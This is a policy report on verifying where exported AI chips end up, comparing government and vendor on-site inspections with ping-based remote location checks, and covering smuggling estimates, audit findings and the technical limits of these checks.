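# Remote location checks or on-site inspections: verifying where exported AI chips are within a month of shipment

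## Why exported AI chips are checked, and what the proposal would change

An AI chip is a data-center processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), powerful enough to fall under United States export controls. Companies use thousands of these chips to train and run large AI systems. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China and some other countries to keep rival states from building advanced AI on American hardware. The restrictions still apply after a chip leaves the country, but they are hard to enforce once it is abroad. A chip can be sold legally to a buyer in Malaysia and turn up in Shenzhen weeks later. Moving an exported chip to a place or holder that its export terms do not allow is called diversion.

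American officials now rely mainly on visits to a small share of buyers to confirm where exported chips ended up. One proposal would replace those visits with a remote check within a month of shipment, using the chip's replies over a network to help show where it is.

### The controlled chips and the agency in charge

Export rules sort goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, so the controls apply whether the chips are shipped loose or inside a server. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require location checks on exported chips, covers the same two categories, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

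The rules on which chips a company may export have changed several times. The Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023. In April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had developed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that requirement in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, treats each tightening as an added incentive to smuggle. It cites a *Financial Times* report that over $1 billion in AI chips reached China illegally during the roughly three months that the H20 requirement was in force.

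The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces these controls. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described its methods to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own breaches, and checks on buyers abroad. These checks include post-shipment verifications, in which BIS confirms that exported goods are in the right place and with the right party. A series of criminal cases shows that these methods catch smugglers. Feldgoise thinks it would be impossible to stop all smuggling, and says the aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings. A check can serve that aim even if it misses many individual chips.

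BIS is short of people and money for the work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources "extremely constrained". Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

### From designer to user

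Part of the difficulty is how companies sell these chips. An American firm designs the chip, but a factory abroad usually makes it, so it may never pass through a place where US officers could seize it. The designer often does not sell to the final user either. A server manufacturer builds the chip into a machine and sells it to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the user. Feldgoise told Tavenner that each sale is an opportunity for diversion. Each sale also puts another company between the designer and whoever holds the chip.

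An invoice is a poor guide to where a chip went. In its fiscal year 2025, Nvidia booked $23.7 billion, 18 percent of its revenue, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped there, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). These figures are not evidence of diversion. Nvidia's explanation was that customers centralize their invoicing in Singapore, which is legal and common.

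Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the publication Transformer how smuggled chips usually reach China. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

Two cases are much larger than the rest. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men tied to the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), including a co-founder. According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, $2.5 billion in servers went to a pass-through company that could not store or use that many, and brokers moved most of them on to China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to late 2025, but Nvidia could catalog the equivalent of only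 about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 or so are.

Smaller flows appear in public records. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips through little-known intermediaries. Together, these shipments and purchases total about $15 million, well under one percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi writes that her findings almost certainly understate the true volume because they include only chips named in documents.

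Diverted chips also go to countries other than China. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The large estimates don't include such cases.

### How many chips go astray

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. She does not name the source, but the figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips, which has a 90 percent confidence interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Location checks depend on the number of chips, not their computing power. A similar figure from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk measures computing power: 452,000 "H100-equivalents", or the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same computing capacity as the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median in that unit is about 660,000, roughly a third of all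 the AI computing power in China. This is higher than its chip count because many of the smuggled chips are newer and faster than an H100.

Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways and combined the results, giving somewhat more weight to the first. For the first estimate, the researchers listed every alleged case of diversion from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced that figure to account for false or overstated allegations and for chips that may never have arrived in China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. For the second, they multiplied the number of vendors in the Chinese gray market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman.

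Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up for undetected cases. Before any discounts, 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 percent of all smuggling has come to light, and 2.8 million if only 10 percent has. Epoch AI settled on a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect something like a quarter to a third of offenses. It gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The estimate also depends heavily on two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for more than four-fifths of the alleged total. For Megaspeed, the model's range for chips diverted to China runs from zero to 50,000.

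The two routes give similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence isn't independent, since some of the same chips are probably counted in both. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) also has a wide range. Extrapolating from known cases, it put the 2024 figure at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The safest reading is that diversion runs to six figures over the two years, but nobody can say with confidence whether the total is closer to 200,000 or 900,000.

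Nvidia long disputed that its AI chips were being diverted. On May 17, 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg News in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed to the size of the company's systems, one of the newest of which weighs nearly two tonnes, and said that customers know the rules and monitor themselves, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). After the Supermicro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether such remarks had misled the officials who license Nvidia's exports, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

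Huang changed his answer on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a global supply chain with many tiers, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips. Nvidia and the government now agree that diversion happens, so the debate is about how to find it.

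### The proposal and its three versions

Under the proposal, a remote location check would replace a manual visit as the way to establish, within a month of an AI chip's shipment, whether the chip is in its approved location, the place named in its license or sale terms. A remote location check is any check made over a network without a visit. The leading kind, ping-based location verification, measures how long the chip takes to reply to a trusted server, which limits how far the chip can be from that server.

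The one-month limit has no known source. The deadlines now under discussion are for setting up a system of checks. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, for instance, Avellar selects methods that governments and companies could put in place in about a year. A limit that runs from each shipment is stricter, and it serves here as a test. Smugglers relabel and move chips early, and the companies they use may not exist for long, so a late answer may lead investigators to an empty office.

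People who favor remote checks can mean different things by them, and the differences are clearest when a chip doesn't reply. The chip may be in a warehouse, switched off, offline or in China.

Under full replacement, BIS and the sellers would stop visiting sites to confirm where chips are, leaving the remote check as the only one. If a chip didn't respond, officials could ask the owner for an explanation, but nobody would visit to look for the chip.

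Under a remote-first system, network checks cover as many chips as possible, and inspectors visit when a check flags a problem, such as a chip that does not respond. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends this arrangement, with a central ping-based system and physical inspections to investigate leads. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would also use both methods, requiring a remote tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States and continuing its own visits to customers.

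If exporters can choose the method, one that expects many of its chips not to respond to remote checks may choose visits. CSET recommends giving exporters this choice for a trial period, after which BIS could mandate whatever had worked best. The Chip Security Act comes close to this, since the text that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists on-site audits as one of several acceptable mechanisms. However, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department rather than the exporter. Rehman says she has no legal background, so her reading deserves some caution.

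Only full replacement does away with visits, and it therefore needs the strongest argument.

### The argument for replacement

The case has four premises:

1. Speed: a remote check establishes a chip's location within a month of shipment more often than a visit does.
2. Coverage: it reaches more of the exported chips.
3. Reliability: its results are at least as trustworthy as those of a visit.
4. Cost: it costs less for each diverted chip found.

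If all four hold, the argument runs, there is no reason to keep sending people.

The premise that remote checks are faster than inspections is false if too many chips are still in crates or not yet online when the month ends. The month starts at shipment, and a chip can't respond to a check until it is installed, even though the signal can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. The premise would also be false if inspectors could reach buyers just as soon.

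A remote system's coverage depends on how many chips can take part. If most exported chips lack the necessary software, sit on closed networks or belong to owners who refuse, the system could in principle reach fewer of them than inspectors do. But inspectors now visit so few buyers that it would not need to reach many chips to match them. It is harder to tell whether the chips it reaches would include the diverted ones.

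A check can miss a diversion by passing a diverted chip, or raise a false alarm by flagging a chip that is in its approved location. The premise is false if remote checks make clearly more of these errors than visits. Location checks have a further problem because diversion covers chips with the wrong holder as well as chips in the wrong place. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or might belong to a cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Its location is the same in both cases. But remote checks have to be compared with visits as people actually carry them out. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, and Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

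Cost per diverted chip found is the total cost of a program divided by the number of diverted chips it finds. That number is the number of chips checked, times the share of them that are diverted, times the probability that the check catches a diverted chip. The premise about cost therefore depends partly on coverage and reliability, and it can be true even when reliability is poor. In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips are diverted. Inspectors check 1,000 chips at random and catch 90 percent of the diverted ones among them, finding 18. For the same money, a remote system checks 60,000 chips and catches only 30 percent of the diverted ones among them, but it finds 360, at one-twentieth of the cost per diverted chip found.

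That result assumes that diverted chips respond as often as those that haven't been diverted. If smugglers keep theirs offline and only 50 of the 2,000 respond, the remote system finds 15, and on-site inspections become more cost-effective. The remote system can therefore lose its cost advantage even if prices and timing accuracy stay the same.

The four premises also leave a gap in the argument for full replacement. Each compares the two methods overall, but a method can be better overall and still miss a kind of case that the other catches. A remote check might be faster, broader, cheaper and as reliable on average, yet fail to locate a chip that doesn't respond, even if it sits in a warehouse an inspector could visit. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that visits find too few such chips to be worth their cost. A supporter of the remote-first system can accept the other four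 premises and reject this one.

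## What an on-site inspection involves

An inspector finds a silent chip in a warehouse only if BIS chooses to visit the buyer, the buyer lets the inspector in, and the inspector looks closely enough. BIS makes two kinds of visit to foreign buyers, both called end-use checks. A pre-license check happens before export and tests whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification happens after export and is the visit a remote location check would replace.

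Much of what the public knows about these visits comes from two critical audits published in 2026 by the Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, covers checks related to Russia and Belarus. The second audit, published in June, covers China and Hong Kong. Neither is specifically about AI chips, but the procedure they describe applies to everything BIS controls.

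### From choosing a case to recording a result

Export compliance specialists choose which shipments to inspect. Each year BIS gives them a targeting strategy that prioritizes goods with both civilian and military uses, emerging technologies and regions of concern. The specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, including those that needed no license, and a supervisor approves their choices. Much of this material covers goods shipped from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan and built into a server there could reach Malaysia without appearing in it. For AI chips, the specialists therefore probably have to rely more on intelligence and tips.

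The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer stationed abroad usually makes the visit, after arranging it with the US embassy and the host government. For countries outside any officer's territory, BIS sends special agents from the United States under its Sentinel program. Officers and agents can enter a building abroad only if the buyer lets them in, and where the host government insists on scheduling the visit, they need its agreement too. So a dishonest buyer will often know they are coming.

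Before the trip, the specialist asks the exporter for the license and its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill or bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and if possible a description or photograph of the product. On site, the officer checks that the buyer can account for the goods and is using them as intended, and collects evidence such as photographs and documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that a check can fail because the recipient cannot show the goods or document what became of them. This wording suggests that a recipient can sometimes pass by documenting what happened to the goods instead of showing them.

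The papers that the auditors list do not include serial numbers, although these are the obvious thing to match for AI chips. Two GPU servers of the same model look alike, so counting them confirms the number of machines but not that they are the ones shipped. The serial number on a server's case identifies the machine, but the GPUs inside, often eight to a server, have their own. To match those, an officer has to open the machine or have someone switch it on and read the numbers through software. This is harder when the servers are still in their crates. A buyer can also tamper with what the officer sees, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors.

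After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A favorable rating means the buyer is complying fully with the license terms and export rules. An unfavorable rating means the officer saw signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use. An "unverified" rating means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer would not cooperate or the company was not at its address.

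Officers carried out 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus from October 2021 to September 2023 (fiscal years 2022 and 2023). BIS rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Checks that left BIS without an answer, as a remote check does when the chip doesn't respond, were thus more than twice as common as checks that revealed a violation.

A favorable rating closes the case. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist must put the company on an internal Watch List, and its future license applications are screened more closely. An unfavorable rating also requires the specialist to open an investigative lead, the first step toward a criminal or administrative case. After an unverified rating, the specialist can nominate the company for the Unverified List, which BIS publishes.

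### When someone blocks the visit

A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but exporters cannot use license exceptions for sales to it, must get a written statement from it before shipping goods that need no license, and must file an electronic record of every shipment. The Entity List is much harsher. Exporters need a license to send a listed company any item its entry covers, and the entry can cover everything under BIS's rules. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments adds companies to that list by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously.

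On October 7, 2022, the day it announced its first broad controls on AI chips, BIS also set deadlines for on-site checks. Under a policy memorandum summarized by the legal publisher JD Supra, a check must take place within 60 days of BIS's request. If the host government has prevented it by then, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If BIS still cannot complete the check after another 60 days, it starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on October 7, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

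To make the second step possible, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the grounds for the Entity List to include companies "at significant risk" of acting against US interests. One example in the rule of what creates such a risk is a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate, which BIS concedes may be outside the company's control. A law-abiding firm can lose access to American technology because officials in its own country will not schedule a visit, so it has a strong reason to lobby them.

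There are signs that the pressure worked in China. The 2022 rule added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine that BIS had verified. BIS later removed another 27 entities after verifying them, according to the law-firm alert *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. The number of post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, the first year under the policy. That rise may reflect better cooperation or just more requests from BIS.

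The policy is less effective against the smugglers described earlier. A shell company set up to move one batch of servers can close long before the 120 days are up, and its owners can register another. Even the first 60-day period is twice as long as the one-month limit in the replacement proposal.

### The officers and their workload

BIS's count of its inspectors, given in its reply to the inspector general's May audit, is dated because it covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The bureau then had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations, three of which it had opened in 2022, and two special agents who traveled from the United States. Over those two years it recorded 2,988 end-use checks of both kinds, or about 1,500 a year. If the officers and agents had done all of them, each would have averaged a little over two a week. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*,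 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Malaysia and Singapore.

The total today may be higher, because Congress has since given BIS money to hire more officers. The administration has also requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027. Avellar doubts that even this would give BIS enough resources for its task, and blames the shortfall on outdated technology as well as the budget.

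### The audit on China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's June audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), reviewed all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. To check whether BIS had carried these out on time and followed up on violations, the auditors compared the case records with BIS's own deadlines and interviewed the people responsible. They did not assess how well officers inspect goods on site, and they left the question of how cases were chosen to the May audit.

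| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications | US exports to China and Hong Kong (millions) | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | about 10,300 |

The auditors say that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. The five-year total works out at far less than that, about one export in 14,600. These figures are easy to misread because they are based on all US exports to China and Hong Kong, including goods that BIS does not control. The share of controlled goods that officers check must therefore be higher. BIS objected to a similar statistic in its reply to the May audit, saying that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that farm products, for example, don't need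 a national security inspection.

The objection is fair. The table shows how few visits BIS makes, but it can't be used to calculate what share of AI chips inspectors see. It also leaves out the visits that matter most for chip smuggling. A smuggled GPU usually has a declared destination such as Malaysia, so an officer would go there to check on it, and these totals would not include that visit.

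Of the 642 verifications BIS selected, 99 were still open months or years later, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those 99. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million, but the public version of the audit blacks out what they were. In most of the other 76 cases, someone had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable visit and five days after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years.

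Because the cases stayed open, specialists opened no investigative lead in five of them. In 13, they failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on the Watch List, so those parties could be involved in new license applications without the extra screening. BIS managers learned about the 99 open cases from the auditors. The bureau's case-management software cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to look through the cases one at a time. BIS does not plan to add reminders because it intends to overhaul its computer systems.

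The inspector general's office concluded that BIS "has not taken adequate action" to enforce the controls on China and Hong Kong. It recommended that supervisors track each verification from approval to closure and regularly report open cases to the head of export enforcement. BIS accepted both recommendations but disputed the conclusion, arguing that visits are only one part of its enforcement. It also blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses, although the audited period began more than a year before that administration took office. The inspector general's office replied that end-use checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that exported goods have not been diverted.

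Replacing the visits with remote checks would not fix most of these failures. When a chip does not respond to a check, BIS would still have to open a case, question the owner and put the company on a list. If BIS fell behind on 99 of 642 cases, a system that flags thousands of chips could overwhelm it.

### What the Russia and Belarus audit adds

For the May audit, auditors interviewed the eight BIS specialists who had selected the checks. Most did not know about or did not use the bureau's targeting guidelines, and none carried out a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and in spreadsheets, which one senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. One specialist searched for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Inspections based on records that old cannot verify where chips are within a month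 of shipment.

Record-keeping was also poor. The auditors examined 157 of the 676 checks, including every one with an unfavorable result and 25 with favorable results. For 111 of the 157, the case file lacked shipping records or the evidence officers had collected on site. Specialists later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Failed checks are heavily overrepresented in the sample, so the proportion of incomplete files may be lower among all 676. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping papers it was supposed to be based on.

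Follow-up was slow here too. Specialists never put 15 of the 94 unverified companies on the Watch List, took more than a year to add another 23, and added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. In one case, a company that was supposed to receive goods in Hong Kong did not answer BIS's request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, but no specialist nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

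BIS mainly defended these checks by arguing that almost 20 percent had a result other than favorable, which in its view shows that they work. The figure does suggest that specialists can pick out suspicious buyers, even with poor tools. But it doesn't measure how many violators they missed, and the Office of Inspector General found that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance. This is a problem for both sides of the debate over replacing the checks, because a new method would have to outperform them and nobody has measured how well they work.

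BIS agreed to four of the six recommendations. It refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that officers would rush to meet an arbitrary number. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

These complaints date back to at least 2004, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* that post-shipment verification gave only limited assurance about where goods were and how buyers used them. In 2020, the inspector general's office reported that specialists used inconsistent methods to choose cases and that some checks had stayed open for years.

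### Visits by sellers and hired auditors

Chip companies inspect their customers too. In July 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia was sending field inspectors and telephoning customers to check that their businesses were genuine. After Nvidia announced new compliance measures on November 30, TechRadar reported that the company "will now send inspectors" to customers' sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), though Nvidia had written that it "will continue" post-shipment verifications. That statement does not specify how many customers Nvidia visits, how it chooses them or what its inspectors count.

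Nvidia uses the same name for these visits as BIS does, but as a seller it can write a right of entry into its sales contracts instead of arranging each visit through an embassy. It should also know which serial numbers it shipped, and it can refuse to supply a customer who fails an inspection. But it cannot put anyone on a government list, it may not know the final user if the chips have passed through several resellers, and it may lose a large account if an inspector finds a problem. The two cases described earlier are not encouraging, since Nvidia could not account for all of Megaspeed's GPUs, and an order large enough to require an inspection still appears among the alleged diversions Epoch AI lists.

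IAPS proposes a middle course, in which exporters would hire private auditors to make random visits. BIS would approve the auditors and their audit plans, and could penalize an auditor who failed to carry out a plan. Different kinds of companies that met BIS's standards could compete for the work. IAPS estimates, "with high uncertainty", that three BIS employees could start the program in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. BIS had about that many people stationed abroad in 2023, but the program's staff would supervise inspectors instead of traveling to every site themselves.

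The weak point is the auditor's incentive. An exporter that pays for its own audits may prefer a firm that finds little, and auditors competing on price have a reason to keep visits short. Penalties would counter this only if BIS repeated some audits to see what the auditors had missed, which would again take officers' time. The plan is also not yet usable because, as Avellar points out, BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors.

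### Video and mail-in inspections

Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too labor-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. One cheaper substitute is a video inspection, in which someone at the data center carries a camera past the servers while an inspector watches remotely. A recording made in advance is of little use if the inspector directs the walk and asks without warning to see a particular rack or serial number. But the inspector sees only what the camera shows, and Avellar considers video easier to stage than a visit because a buyer could film in a different building, move the same machines between two calls, or use AI to generate a false feed.

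CSET judged the possible methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. Video and mail-in inspections did not meet the security criterion.

In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends the evidence to the inspector. If the owner posts the chip itself, the inspector can be sure that it exists and can examine it more thoroughly than an officer could in a crowded server room. However, a parcel from Malaysia shows only that somebody there could get hold of the chip, which may have spent the previous month in Shenzhen and may return there afterwards. The owner also has to take a working chip out of its server and do without it until the inspector returns it, which makes frequent checks of a large data center impractical.

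## How a remote location check works

In a remote location check, the chip stays in its server instead of being mailed to an inspector, and it has to reply over the network within thousandths of a second. The owner may be the smuggler and controls the building, the cables and most of the software around the chip, so the check needs evidence that the owner can't forge. Ping-based location verification gets that evidence from a secret key inside the chip and from the speed of light, while more familiar ways of locating a device use neither.

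### Satellites and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is more precise than any ping. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites, usually to within 3 to 100 meters according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report that compared the main ways of locating a chip. But the signals are faint at ground level, and AI Frontiers notes that they often can't get through the walls of a data center. The owner would have to put an antenna outside and run a cable to the servers, and could instead connect that cable to a device that generates fake signals. Ordinary GPS signals aren't authenticated, and IAPS puts the price of equipment that can fake them at about $200. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate some of their signals, but an owner could still, in principle, pick up genuine signals in Malaysia and relay them to a chip in Shenzhen.

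Looking up the location of a chip's internet address is easier and even less secure. Databases list the likely location of each address, and websites use them to decide which films a visitor may watch. But the address belongs to whichever machine connects directly to the internet, and an AI chip usually connects through several other machines. If the owner routes the traffic through a rented computer in Kuala Lumpur, the database will show Kuala Lumpur.

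Phones also find their position from nearby Wi-Fi routers and cell towers. A chip would need an antenna to do this, and someone would have to map the transmitters and keep the map current. Mike Borza of the chip-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the map of Wi-Fi hotspots Google made several years ago is already obsolete. In the same article, Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, describes systems that continually ping their neighbors and detect if one disappears. This would catch someone who removed a single server but not a smuggler who moved the whole cluster, because it shows only that the machines are together. The largest known smuggling cases involve thousands of servers.

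### The exchange between server and chip

A ping-based check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key held in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature comes from the right chip.
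4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The chip signs a message by putting it through a calculation that uses a secret number, the private key. Nobody without that key can produce the same signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In attestation, a device uses such a signature to prove to a distant party which device is replying. In fuller versions, it also proves what software it is running. Recent AI chips can already do this, because cloud customers want proof that their data is on a genuine and properly configured machine. Avellar therefore expects that chip makers can add location checks with just a firmware update (new built-in software), without changing the hardware.

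The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise the owner could record one reply, ship the chip to China and play back the recording. Tee and Happel (2026) add in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the owner must not be able to predict the challenges, and that there must be too many possible challenges to answer them all in advance.

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen but leaves an ordinary computer running at the old address. That computer can't sign a challenge because the key is in Shenzhen, so it has to forward the challenge there. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the detour adds at least 26 milliseconds (ms) through optical fiber. A landmark in Singapore should get a reply within 1 or 2 ms, so it will detect the delay. The check needs both the signature and the timing, because the computer in Malaysia could reply quickly without a signature,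 or get a valid signature from Shenzhen if there were no time limit.

Most AI chips can't handle network connections, so the server's main processor, the CPU, passes messages in and out. A technical outline also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven academics, specifies that the CPU should relay only messages the AI chip has signed and must never hold a copy of the key. The owner also has to cooperate, because most data center firewalls block pings from outside.

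In the four steps above, the landmark times the reply, so the chip's owner can't tamper with the clock. The chip can instead send the ping and time the reply itself, but then the owner may try to impersonate a landmark. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a private data center can imitate the addresses of Google's servers, so that a chip appears to be 5 ms from one of them. When the chip does the timing, the landmarks therefore have to sign their messages too.

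Letting the chip do the timing can protect its owner's privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure modules attached to AI chips, describes a device that works out its own position and reports only that it is inside a permitted area, without revealing its position to the landmark. But this design requires more trust in the hardware than the simple version, and the chips that smugglers are moving today do not yet have these modules.

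### From time to distance

The conversion from time to distance is a single formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Processing time is how long the chip takes to sign. Subtracting it from the round-trip time and dividing by two gives the one-way travel time.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and about 300 km per millisecond in empty space, which is the physical limit. A radio link through air can nearly reach that limit. A regulator who uses the fiber speed to estimate distance assumes that the signal traveled through fiber the whole way. Using the physical limit requires no assumption about the route, but it makes every estimated distance 50% larger.

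If a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply with 4 ms of round-trip travel time, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away at fiber speed, or 600 km at the strict limit, the speed of light in a vacuum. Mainland China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there on either assumption. A round trip that long would take almost 20 ms through fiber, and about 13 ms even at the strict limit.

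The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi is much less useful. The chip is again within 400 km, but the Chinese border is only about 140 km from Hanoi, and the circle includes Nanning, a Chinese city of several million people. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive in less than 1.4 ms, or about 0.9 ms at the strict limit. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a 2024 blog post, does a similar calculation for Seoul, which is 38 km from North Korea. There the reply has to arrive within 0.38 ms, or 0.25 ms at the strict limit.

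The Singapore result, a 4 ms reply, shows that the chip isn't in China, which is the main concern, but it can't confirm that the chip is at the location approved in its export license. The chip could be in a data center in Singapore, in southern Malaysia or on the Indonesian island of Batam.

Processing time matters at these distances because each millisecond of error shifts the result by 100 km, or 150 km at the strict limit. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* assumes that signing takes less than a millisecond, or at least a constant time, but reports no measurement. If the regulator subtracts too little processing time, the circle is larger than necessary, which is harmless. But if the regulator subtracts 3 ms and the owner has sped up the chip so that it signs in 1 ms, the chip could be 200 km farther away than the formula allows. It is therefore safest to subtract only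 the shortest time in which the chip could sign.

### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

Any delay between the landmark and the chip makes the circle larger. Signals follow cables around mountains and coastlines, and they queue when the network is busy. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose. If the owner of the chip near Singapore adds 20 ms, the circle grows by 2,000 km and reaches China, so the regulator can no longer rule out China. The owner cannot, however, manipulate the timing to make a reply arrive before light could have made the trip.

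A quick reply therefore places a machine near the landmark, but a slow reply does not show that it is anywhere else, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) explain in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. A slow reply to a landmark in Singapore can't prove that a chip is in Shenzhen, because it might just as well come from a chip in Johor on a slow network. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an unusually large area of possible locations would itself be a warning sign. It would at least be a reason to test again.

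Some supporters overstate how secure this makes the method. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by the location-technology company GeoComply and an advocacy group, argues that the laws of physics stop anyone from faking a shorter distance between a chip and a server. But Avellar warns that owners could shorten reply times with dark fiber, optical cable that carries only their own traffic. Which of them is right depends on how the regulator converts reply times into distances.

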